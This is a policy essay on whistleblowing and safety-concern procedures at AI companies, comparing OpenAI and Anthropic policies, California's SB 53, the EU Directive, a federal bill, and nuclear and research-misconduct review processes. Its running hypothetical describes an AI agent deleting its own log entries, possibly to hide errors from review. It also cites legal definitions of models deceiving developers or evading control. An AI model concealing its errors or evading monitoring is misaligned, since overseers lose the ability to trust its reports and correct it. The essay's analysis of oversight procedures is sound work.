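- **Independence.** OpenAI does not show how far the compliance team is independent of its lawyers, its human resources staff and its executives. In misconduct cases, the investigator discusses the findings with "need-to-know partners" and then agrees the outcome with a manager.
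- **Monitoring.** OpenAI names no measures of how well the system works and promises no regular reports on it to the board, staff or public.

AIWI also found that the policy omits several duties under California law, though it noted that OpenAI may fulfill some of them without writing them down. Unwritten practices are of limited use to an employee deciding whether to trust the channel.

Protection for anonymous reporters also changed. In 2024 OpenAI prohibited staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. In the new policy, OpenAI does not repeat this ban but tells staff that it cannot access the technical data that would identify them. That assurance would not help Ruth much if only four people had tested the agent.

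### What other companies have published

Anthropic's public policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published commitments on managing severe risks from its models. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Anthropic wrote the RSP reporting policy for employees and board members, but evaluators and research partners can apparently use the channel too. Anthropic posted an updated version on 24 March 2026.

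Employees may get a more definite answer from this channel than from OpenAI's safety review, because it is usually easier to tell whether the company broke a commitment than whether it used good judgement. But the channel covers only what the company has committed to. When Anthropic revised the RSP in 2026, it made clear that it remained free to pause development even where the RSP did not require it. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause in such a case disagrees with the company's decision but has no breach to report.

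Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the RSP. Ruth's deleted log entries would not obviously be a breach or an emergency, so that leaves the forum, which Anthropic does not describe as anonymous. Since October, she could probably also show the log to METR's staff inside the company.

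The best source on the other large developers is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. In late 2025 it found no public whistleblowing policy specific to Google DeepMind. Google's code of conduct lists where staff can raise concerns and prohibits retaliation. Meta's code is similar and refers to a separate whistleblower policy, which the institute could not find. xAI had published only a statement that its employees can raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies.

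Little seems to have changed by mid-2026. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, rates six developers and credits only OpenAI with having published a policy. None of the six publishes outcomes, such as how many reports it received and resolved. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% released statistics on whistleblowing cases.

### What the companies say they can do

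The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies about the parts of their systems that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered at least some of the questions on whistleblowing. Meta does not appear among the respondents. The institute allowed companies to skip questions and warned them that it would publish their answers.

| Company | Can investigators hire outside experts without approval? | What AI expertise can they use? | What deadlines apply? |
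|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Experts inside the company | None, before the 2026 policy |
| Anthropic | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Its own experts, others inside the company, and a budget for outside ones | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 |
| xAI | Yes | No answer | None |

The first column suggests that all four companies could ask a virologist about a worrying answer without a manager's permission. In reply to a separate question, though, OpenAI did not claim a budget for hiring outside AI experts without approval. Perhaps its investigators can hire other kinds of specialist, or have the authority but must ask for the money. In its 2026 policy, OpenAI promises "relevant subject matter experts" but does not make clear whether any come from outside. None of the four companies has published how often it has used the authority described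 in the first column.

Google DeepMind gave the strongest answers. It said that people who report concerns can go to its leaders, and even to regulators, if it misses a deadline. These claims are hard to check because the details are in internal policies. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google in the bottom three. That evaluation was not specifically about AI safety, but it is a reason to be cautious about the company's description of itself.

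These answers are self-reported, and at least one is overstated. OpenAI chose "Full" when asked whether its policy protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups, but its note on the answer mentions only government agencies. In the 2026 version of the policy, OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. It mentions possible protection for going to the media only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law grants it in limited circumstances.

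The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave OpenAI 10 points for protecting public disclosure, the highest score it gave anyone. It was much stricter with Google, which got no points for acknowledging reports within seven days despite saying that it does. Small differences between the companies' total scores therefore mean little. The larger pattern is more informative:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
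|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| How the company investigates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these companies had given staff several ways to send a report but had disclosed very little about what they did with reports afterward. OpenAI's 2026 policy has since improved its standing on misconduct, but AIWI's assessment suggests that nothing has changed on appeals.

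### Having auditors check the procedure

A board could find out whether its company's procedure works by having someone independent review the cases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers set up internal audit teams, as banks and listed companies do. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine.

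The proposal distinguishes audits of models, of the technical systems around them, and of governance, which includes how concerns move up the company. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive. The results of governance audits also stay valid longest, because lines of authority change less often than models do.

An auditor could take a random sample of closed safety concerns and check who saw each one, how long the answer took and what evidence the reviewers used. If a company closed 60 concerns in a year and nobody looked at any evidence in six of them, an auditor who read 20 randomly chosen files would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the six. Reading 20 files might take a week or two, and the auditor wouldn't need to learn how to build a model.

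Staff auditors keep secrets inside the company but may be reluctant to embarrass their employer. An outside firm is more independent, but giving it access creates another way for information to leak. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists and controls what each of them sees. They also cite researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Reporting to the board will not protect an auditor much if the board rarely challenges the chief executive.

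At OpenAI, an auditor would need to do more than check that staff followed the procedure. The compliance team could handle every safety concern as the policy describes without anyone testing the claims about the models, and the auditor would find no fault. The auditor should also pick a few closed concerns about model behaviour each year and have specialists retest them. This takes more resources, because the specialists must understand the models and have access to the versions the employees used. But if they retested ten closed concerns and found that three were right, the board would know that its review process was closing concerns about real problems.

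## What California, federal and EU law require

A company can change its own procedure for safety concerns at any time, but California and the European Union now set legal minimums. US federal law sets none for AI companies, although a bill to protect their whistleblowers has been before Congress since May 2025. An employee needs to know what each law requires the company to do with her concern and whom she may tell about it.

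| Law | What the company must do | Whom the employee may tell |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for staff who work on severe AI risks | Not retaliate; if large, also run an anonymous channel with monthly updates | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5, for employees generally | Not retaliate | A government agency or someone with authority in the company, about a breach of law |
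| EU Whistleblower Directive | Acknowledge in 7 days, follow up diligently, give feedback in 3 months | The company or an authority, and in narrow circumstances the public |
| US trade-secret immunity | Nothing | An official or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected breach of law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Not retaliate | The US Attorney General, a regulator, Congress, or someone in the company who can act |

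Suppose Ruth's AI agent deleted entries from its log in 4 of 60 test runs. She thinks the agent may be hiding its errors, and her company plans to release it next month. She has no reason to think that anyone at the company has broken the law.

### Who counts as a covered employee in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a general AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

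California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a 2025 draft that would have protected contractors too, but the final definition mentions only employees.

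If Ruth's job is to test agents for deception, she almost certainly counts. If she only checks whether the agent finishes long tasks, the company could argue that she assesses its performance rather than its risks. An engineer who maintains the billing system and happens to see the deletions probably doesn't count.

But people outside risk work also find problems. Shane Jones did not work on Microsoft's AI team, and Blake Lemoine was testing LaMDA for bias. It is unclear whether either would have qualified under SB 53 if it had applied to them.

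Ruth may be able to find out whether she is covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year. If Ruth gets the yearly letter, the company evidently regards her as covered, but she can't tell either way from a notice displayed at work.

### Which dangers qualify

A covered employee doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

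- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. If a chatbot's drug-dosage advice seriously injured 500 people over a year, each in a separate conversation, no single incident would come close to the threshold. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company releasing a model that users can persuade to carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. These attacks would fall below the threshold unless they also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The company could also argue that the attacks had human oversight because users were directing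 them.

Ruth's agent may be evading its developer's control, but she also has to connect the deletions to a possible disaster. This would be difficult if the agent only formats spreadsheets and much easier if it will manage a power company's computers. She can be wrong about the agent and still have had reasonable cause. If an expert answers a general question by saying that deletions just before a review are a recognised warning sign, her belief looks more reasonable than if she relied on her own impression.

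The deletions might also count as a "critical safety incident". This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The company must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A large developer that doesn't report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

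Whether the company has broken the law may therefore depend on whether the agent was concealing errors or tidying up, and Ruth cannot tell which. The company also has a reason to prefer the tidying explanation, because it would then have nothing to report.

Ruth should also read the safety framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow. If her company promised in it to keep complete logs of what its agents do, ignoring the deletions could break the law even if they were harmless.

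### What the company owes someone who reports

A large developer must offer "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, it must update the reporter on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report.

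The company needs a two-way messaging system to update someone whose name it doesn't know. Investigators could also use it to ask Ruth which version of the agent she tested and what instructions the agent had, which would help her case more than the updates would.

These duties would have improved on the 52 days of silence Jones got from OpenAI. But the law doesn't prescribe a technical method or a standard of proof for deciding whether a concern is right. It also doesn't require an independent investigator or set a deadline for the company to reach a conclusion. Ruth's company could write to her every month that it was still investigating, then close the case without repeating a single test run.

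The quarterly report to directors is a better safeguard, because a director can ask what the investigators tested. But it may come too late, since a concern raised just after one report could take almost three months to reach directors. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in less than a week.

SB 53 sets a standard of proof for retaliation lawsuits, in a section whose current text is on FindLaw. If Ruth lost her job, she would have to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This favours the employee, which is reasonable because the company holds most of the records about why it fired her.

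Ruth should be careful about which state office she contacts. SB 53 lists the Attorney General as a recipient of protected reports, but not the Office of Emergency Services, even though the latter accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This will be the first official information outsiders get on how staff use the law, though it will not include concerns that companies handle internally.

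### The older California law and Devin Kim's lawsuit

An employee who doesn't qualify under SB 53 can still rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects people who report a breach of any law, including SB 53, to a government agency or within their company. It would protect the billing engineer if she reported that the company had concealed a critical safety incident, but probably not if she reported only that the agent deletes log entries.

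A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may test how far this older protection extends. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected his calls for safety measures on the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. His claims are unproven, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

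The dismissal came more than three months before SB 53 took effect. Kim alleges in his complaint that by neglecting safety, xAI "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. A warning that Grok was merely dangerous would not fit the older law well, so his lawyers had good reason to mention unlawful acts.

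The court may have to decide whether warning that a company will probably break the law counts as reporting a breach. If such a warning counts, an employee with a safety concern could gain protection by identifying the offence she expects. But the court might not need to decide this, for example if it finds that Ba had an unrelated reason to fire Kim. Under SB 53, a covered employee's warning about weapons could qualify for protection without any breach of law, though a warning about discrimination would still require one.

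California judges can also find a dismissal wrongful because it violates a clearly established public policy, even where no statute applies. This protection is hard to rely on when deciding whether to speak because, as LawAI warns, it is often hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help, whether a court will apply it.

### The EU's duty to follow up

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. A company must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up diligently, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so details vary.

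Under the Directive, follow-up means assessing whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. Feedback must cover what the company has done or plans to do, and why. A letter telling Ruth only that her concern was unsupported would not be enough. The requirement to give reasons is an important advantage over SB 53, which requires a company to report only its progress and actions.

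The Directive does not define "diligent", and it lists closing the case as one possible form of follow-up. Suppose Ruth's agent does delete entries in 4 of every 60 runs. An investigator who repeated the test 10 times under the same conditions would miss the deletions about half the time, while one who repeated it 44 times would miss them about 5% of the time. An authority reviewing the case could reasonably expect the larger test, since running an agent another 34 times takes little effort.

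Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the Directive to cover breaches of the Act. Before then, an employee with a concern about AI had to connect it to another area the Directive covers, such as product safety or data protection, to be protected. The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for reports in November 2025, so for some months people could report breaches of the Act without being sure of protection. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so an employee should check that the relevant duty already applies.

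A breach in this sense includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and an employee may report a breach before it happens if it is very likely. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and assess and reduce serious risks. If Ruth's company planned to release such a model without looking into the deletions at all, she might have reasonable grounds to report it. She probably would not have them if experts had studied the deletions carefully and managers had decided to accept the risk, even if she thought the managers were wrong.

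She can report to her company or go straight to an authority. The authority must normally give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. She may include trade secrets if she reasonably believes disclosing them is necessary to reveal the breach.

Going public is much riskier. The Directive protects employees who do so only if they meet certain conditions. They must have already reported to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, or have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation. Four runs with missing log entries would not normally meet any of these conditions.

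### Trade secrets and contracts under federal law

No general US federal statute protects private-sector employees from retaliation for reporting a danger, although specific statutes cover railroad workers and some others. Federal law offers employees some protection from being sued or prosecuted over the information they report.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that the company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI).

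Ruth does not suspect a violation, so the immunity doesn't clearly cover her even when she talks to a lawyer. She should first describe the problem in general terms and ask how much more she can safely say. The lawyer may spot a possible violation she missed, such as a failure to report the deletions under SB 53.

Contracts can also keep an employee from speaking. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, though no court had required it to. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but that would not help Ruth if she wanted to send the log to a professor.

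### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a federal whistleblower law specifically for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the committee responsible for health, education and labour, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

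The bill has gained supporters but has not become law. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to speed it up by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one, though its support from both parties should help.

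The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job, so the billing engineer would qualify. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Someone who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

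Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support the bill in their analysis for AIWI, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), but want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. They argue that this wording would require an employee to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while the company could cite even a superficial response as a defence.

Their objection is a good one, and Ruth's case shows a further problem. When she first tells her manager about the deletions, the company has had no chance to respond. On a strict reading, her first report might have no protection, although it is the one a careful company should want most. The wording could encourage staff to give their employer time to act before they go to the government. Congress could keep that benefit by protecting every internal report of a danger and applying the condition only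 to reports made outside the company.

Another proposal in Congress could weaken California's protections. A House package would replace state safety laws for the most advanced models, including California's, with federal rules, according to the office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote it (cited in Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry. If SB 53's whistleblower sections disappeared before Congress passed a replacement, Ruth would again have to show a breach of law.

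### The legal position of an outside expert

None of these laws lists independent scientists among the people an employee may tell. In California, if her concern qualifies, Ruth can show the log to the Attorney General's staff, who may know nothing about AI agents, but she has no similar right to show it to a researcher who studies them.

Under the EU Directive, Ruth could be protected for telling a newspaper in an emergency, but a private email to a professor is neither a report nor a public disclosure. The Directive also protects "facilitators", people who help someone to report in a work-related context. A colleague who helped Ruth write her report would qualify, but a professor she had never worked with probably would not.

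There are reasons to treat scientists differently from officials and lawyers. Officials and lawyers usually have a legal duty to keep what they hear confidential, while a professor may be advising a competitor. LawAI points out that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain its rivals' secrets by hiring their staff. These are good arguments for limiting what an employee may show an expert and for binding the expert to secrecy, but they don't justify leaving the employee without a lawful way to get an expert opinion on the evidence.

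The company may also sue an outside expert who accepts a trade secret knowing that the sender had no right to share it. If Ruth emailed her log to a researcher, the researcher's safest response would be to leave the attachment unopened and ask her to put her question in general terms.

Outside experts whom a company allows to see its secrets have little protection if they report what they find. SB 53 covers only the developer's own employees. Gitau and colleagues warn that the federal bill would leave out researchers at independent evaluation organisations, who often test a model under a partnership and not as the developer's contractors. METR's unpaid work at OpenAI, for example, could be left out. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The EU Directive already covers people who work for a company's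 contractors and suppliers, though an unpaid evaluator might have to argue that it counts as a contractor or supplier.

For now, Ruth has a few lawful ways to get expert help:

- **Ask a general question.** She needs nobody's permission if she reveals nothing confidential, but the expert cannot judge her agent.
- **Ask the company to hire an expert.** The expert can sign a confidentiality agreement and study the log, but the company chooses the expert and can refuse.
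- **Go through a lawyer.** If Ruth may lawfully give the lawyer the log, the lawyer can work out whether an expert may see it too.
- **Report to an authority and suggest an expert.** Officials can decide whether to consult that person, but Ruth needs a concern that qualifies.

Asking the company is the simplest option if Ruth trusts it, and she should do so in writing. No law discussed here requires the company to agree. Lawmakers could change this by requiring a large developer to get an independent opinion when a covered employee reports a technical danger that the developer's own staff cannot judge. If the developer did not do so within 30 days, the employee could show the relevant records in confidence, but only to an expert on a list kept by the Attorney General.

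## How nuclear regulation and research misconduct rules handle disputed concerns

None of the laws in the previous section sets out a method for deciding whether a technical concern is right. Two older fields have detailed procedures for such disputes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, lets its staff challenge the agency's technical positions before a panel of experts. American universities and research institutes follow federal rules when someone accuses a researcher of faking results.

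### Challenging the nuclear regulator from inside

An NRC employee who thinks the agency is wrong about a safety question can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The NRC (2023) set out the procedure in a management directive, parts of which it changed in 2026. Contractors can also file, but only employees can appeal. A DPO must challenge a position that is already official. Staff who disagree with a draft use a separate "non-concurrence" process, and accusations of misconduct normally go to the agency's Inspector General. OpenAI's two tracks divide concerns in a similar way.

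The filer describes the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and what could happen if the agency keeps it, and proposes an alternative. She also lists the expertise needed to judge the issue and may name people she would like on the panel. The NRC does not accept anonymous DPOs, but a manager can file one for an employee who wants to keep their identity confidential.

| Step | Target in 2023 (business days) | The filer's part |
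|---|---|---|
| Screening | 10 | Confirms that she has discussed the issue with managers, or explains why not |
| Attempt at a quick settlement | 10 | Can accept it or continue |
| Choosing the panel | 10 | Nominates members |
| Panel review and report | 75 | Agrees on a summary of the issues and receives the report |
| Decision | 30 | Receives the decision and the reasons for it |

These targets add up to 135 business days, or about six months. The panel normally has three members, including one from the filer's list. Its chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from a different office, and cannot be the filer's immediate boss or that person's boss. The NRC excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position. The other two members can outvote the filer's nominee, but the nominee can make sure they understand the filer's best argument.

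The panel first writes a short summary of the issues and asks the filer to agree to it. This prevents the common mistake of investigating a question the filer didn't raise, and makes it harder for the filer to add new complaints whenever an old one fails. The panel may not consider the filer's qualifications or possible motives. If it lacks the expertise it needs, it can consult people outside the agency, such as national laboratory scientists, after a reasonable check that they have no interest in the outcome.

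The panel's report must be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand how the panel reached its conclusions, but it is only advisory. A senior manager makes the decision and must explain it just as clearly. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal and should point to technical flaws in the decision. Most appeals go to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, whose decision is final.

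The filer can ask the NRC to publish the closed case. Managers decide whether to publish it and what to redact. The NRC also lists closed cases on an internal website so other employees can see how they ended.

### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon earthquakes

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant on the Californian coast. In 2011 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), sent the NRC a new study of the local geology, including the Shoreline fault, discovered in 2008. In his filing, *Differing Professional Opinion*, Peck pointed out that by PG&E's own analysis, three nearby faults could shake the plant much harder than the earthquake used to set its design basis. He argued that the NRC's response was inconsistent with its regulations and the plant's licence. According to New Times, a local newspaper, he wanted PG&E to apply for a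 licence amendment and the plant to close in the meantime.

Pedersen, the programme manager, told senior management in *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues* that she had received the filing on 19 July 2013 and accepted it on 31 July.

The disagreement was over which earlier earthquake analysis to use for comparison. Peck considered the design earthquake the right standard. Its shaking peaks at 0.4 *g* (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity), and the three faults could produce roughly 0.6 to 0.7 *g*, so by that standard the plant was outside its design basis. But before the plant opened, the NRC had also required PG&E to evaluate it for 0.75 *g*, the shaking expected from a larger offshore fault called the Hosgri. The plant had passed that evaluation, which assumed stronger shaking than the three faults could produce.

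The panel ruled against Peck. It accepted the staff's position that the newly studied faults would shake the plant no harder than the Hosgri earthquake, for which the NRC had already found the plant safe. Peck replied that the Hosgri analysis used less cautious assumptions and could not simply replace the design earthquake in the licence. If he was right about the assumptions, the plant might pass at Hosgri's 0.75 under that analysis and still fail at the new faults' 0.7 under the stricter one.

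The Santa Barbara Independent's summary of Peck's case, *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*, notes that he identified no immediate or significant safety issue. He argued that running a plant outside its design basis erodes the margin that protects it from unforeseen problems. He was also making a claim about what the licence required, so a reply that the plant was safe would have answered only part of his concern.

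He appealed, and the executive director for operations rejected the appeal. According to New Times' *Solid Ground*, the NRC released its response on 10 September 2014, within an hour of an announcement by PG&E, and both found the plant safe from earthquakes. The NRC also published the case file. In internal NRC emails that morning, Pedersen told colleagues to expect a lot of public interest.

The NRC gave reasons for its rejection, so an outsider can identify the exact point on which the two sides disagree, look up the figures and decide who has the better argument. Google, by contrast, rejected Blake Lemoine's claim without publishing the question it examined, its method or its evidence. In *How the NRC got it wrong on Diablo Canyon*, Peck (2014) still thought the NRC was mistaken but acknowledged that it had "carefully considered my recommendations", which is about the best response a company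 can hope for from an employee whose concern it rejects.

However, the NRC took almost 14 months to finish, and the plant kept operating in the meantime. If Peck had been right, people living nearby would have spent those months with a smaller safety margin than the law required.

### Doubts about independence and speed

Some of the programme's critics think it protects the agency's position. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that opposed the plant, called the ruling a "closed-door decision" in *Nuclear regulator again rebuffs safety inspectors concerns of quake safety* (2014) and accused the NRC of suppressing Peck's report for more than a year. Peck had asked for the report to be made public, but outsiders learned of it only when the Associated Press wrote about it in August 2014. Under the 2023 directive, the NRC still shares a filing only with people who need it until the case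 closes. This protects the panel from pressure, but it keeps outside seismologists from spotting a mistake while the panel can still correct it.

The more serious problem is that the manager who rules on a DPO normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. That manager can overrule the panel, and the appeal usually goes to the manager's supervisor. So even if the panel is impartial, people with a stake in the agency's position make the final decision. Requiring written reasons makes unfair decisions easier to detect but doesn't prevent them.

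Filers may also fear for their careers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* says the people who filed two other DPOs risked their careers. The group often criticises the NRC, and before the agency ruled on Peck's DPO, it had concluded that he was right, arguing in *Diablo Canyon* that some of PG&E's evaluations used methods and assumptions the NRC did not accept. The NRC forbids reprisals and lets staff work on a DPO during paid hours, but the ban is hard to enforce when the reprisal is a withheld promotion.

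Others think the programme spends too long on minor issues. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended faster decisions, more ways to settle disagreements without escalating them, and responses scaled to each issue's importance to safety. Congress had already asked for scaled responses in the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear energy law.

In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion (DPO) from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each issue by its safety significance, check whether the agency has already dealt with it, and work on it full time instead of fitting it around their other duties. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said the changes would not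 make reviews less thorough. The agency had tried the new approach on two cases, which took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrence cases rather than DPOs.

Full-time reviewers are an obvious improvement. Ranking issues by safety significance is riskier, because significance is often what is in dispute. The NRC did not think Peck had found a significant safety problem, so under the new system his filing might have received one of the shorter reviews. It would be safer to use the higher of the agency's and the filer's rankings until the panel has looked at the evidence. The NRC already asks filers to rate the safety significance of their issue as high, medium or low. Since staff use the two processes about ten times a year at most, this would add little work.

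### How misconduct rules divide an inquiry into stages

Misconduct rules deal with a different question, whether a particular researcher cheated. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) applies to research funded by agencies such as the National Institutes of Health. The revised rule took effect in January 2025, and institutions had until 1 January 2026 to comply, according to *The Final Rule on Research Misconduct Regulations* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

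Research misconduct means fabricating data, falsifying it, or plagiarising. It does not include honest mistakes or differences of opinion. The researcher's own institution handles the case, and the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees the process. The process has stages, and the institution has to answer a harder question at each one.

| Stage | Question | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
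| Assessment | Would this count as misconduct, and is the allegation credible and specific enough to lead to evidence? | None fixed |
| Inquiry | Does a first look suggest that the allegation may have substance? | 90 days |
| Investigation | Is it more likely than not that the researcher committed misconduct? | 180 days |

The low threshold for an inquiry matters because the person making the allegation rarely has all the evidence. A laboratory assistant may notice that two images in a paper look identical but have no access to the original files. If she had to prove fraud before anyone would look at those files, most fraud would go undiscovered. The institution cannot find anyone guilty at the inquiry stage, which protects the accused.

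The institution must secure the relevant records, such as notebooks and data, before or when it tells the accused about the allegation. It lists the records and stores them safely so that neither side can change them. If the institution shows that a researcher knowingly destroyed records after learning of the allegation, it can treat this as evidence of misconduct. Deleting records before then does not count in the same way. This distinction also makes sense for disappearing messages.

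Investigators need relevant scientific expertise and must not have unresolved conflicts of interest with the people involved. A single official can conduct the inquiry with help from specialists. During the investigation, the institution must interview the accused, the person who made the allegation and other available witnesses, and pursue significant leads.

To find misconduct, the institution must show by a "preponderance of the evidence" (a probability above 50%) that the researcher did what the allegation describes, acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. A researcher who claims an honest mistake must prove it to the same standard.

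The investigators then write a report that lists the evidence and gives a separate conclusion on each allegation. The accused receives a draft and has 30 days to comment. The person who raised the concern has far fewer rights, and the institution does not have to tell her whether the inquiry led to an investigation. This may be defensible when the accused's career is at stake, but it would be a poor way to treat an engineer who has reported a problem with a model she is still working on.

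### Different standards for different actions

The 50% standard suits misconduct cases because a wrong finding can ruin a career, but it is a bad way to decide whether to take precautions against a dangerous model. Suppose a company receives ten safety concerns, each with a 30% chance of being right. If it acts only on concerns that are more likely right than wrong, it will dismiss all ten, and on average three of them will be right.

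The research rules also allow an institution to protect patients in a trial before it knows whether the researcher did anything wrong. The institution must tell ORI immediately, at any stage, if public health or safety is at risk, for example because those patients need protection.

An AI company could likewise require more evidence for more serious responses. A credible report should be enough for the company to save the records. A modest chance of serious harm could justify a temporary restriction, such as keeping an AI agent away from important files. The company should discipline someone only if that person has had a chance to reply and misconduct is more likely than not.

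Requiring proof of intent would suit AI safety concerns even less, because an agent can delete its log without any employee having done wrong. Under the research misconduct rules, a disagreement about how dangerous this is would count as a difference of opinion, which the procedure doesn't cover. A company that used only its misconduct process would therefore reject many correct safety concerns.

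Securing records is at least as important for AI as for laboratory research. When a concern is about a model, the records include the model itself and its logs. OpenAI deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, so METR could not run new experiments on it. A company worried about keeping a dangerous model could store it offline and let only investigators run it.

### Adapting the nuclear panel to an AI company

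The DPO programme is a better model for a disputed technical judgement. An example is the case of Ruth, the engineer whose agent deleted entries from its log in 4 of 60 test runs. Her safety lead thinks the agent was only tidying up. Under a similar procedure, Ruth could nominate a specialist in AI agents, and the company could add two people from outside her project. The three would first agree with Ruth on the questions, such as whether the agent deletes error entries more often than other entries of the same length.

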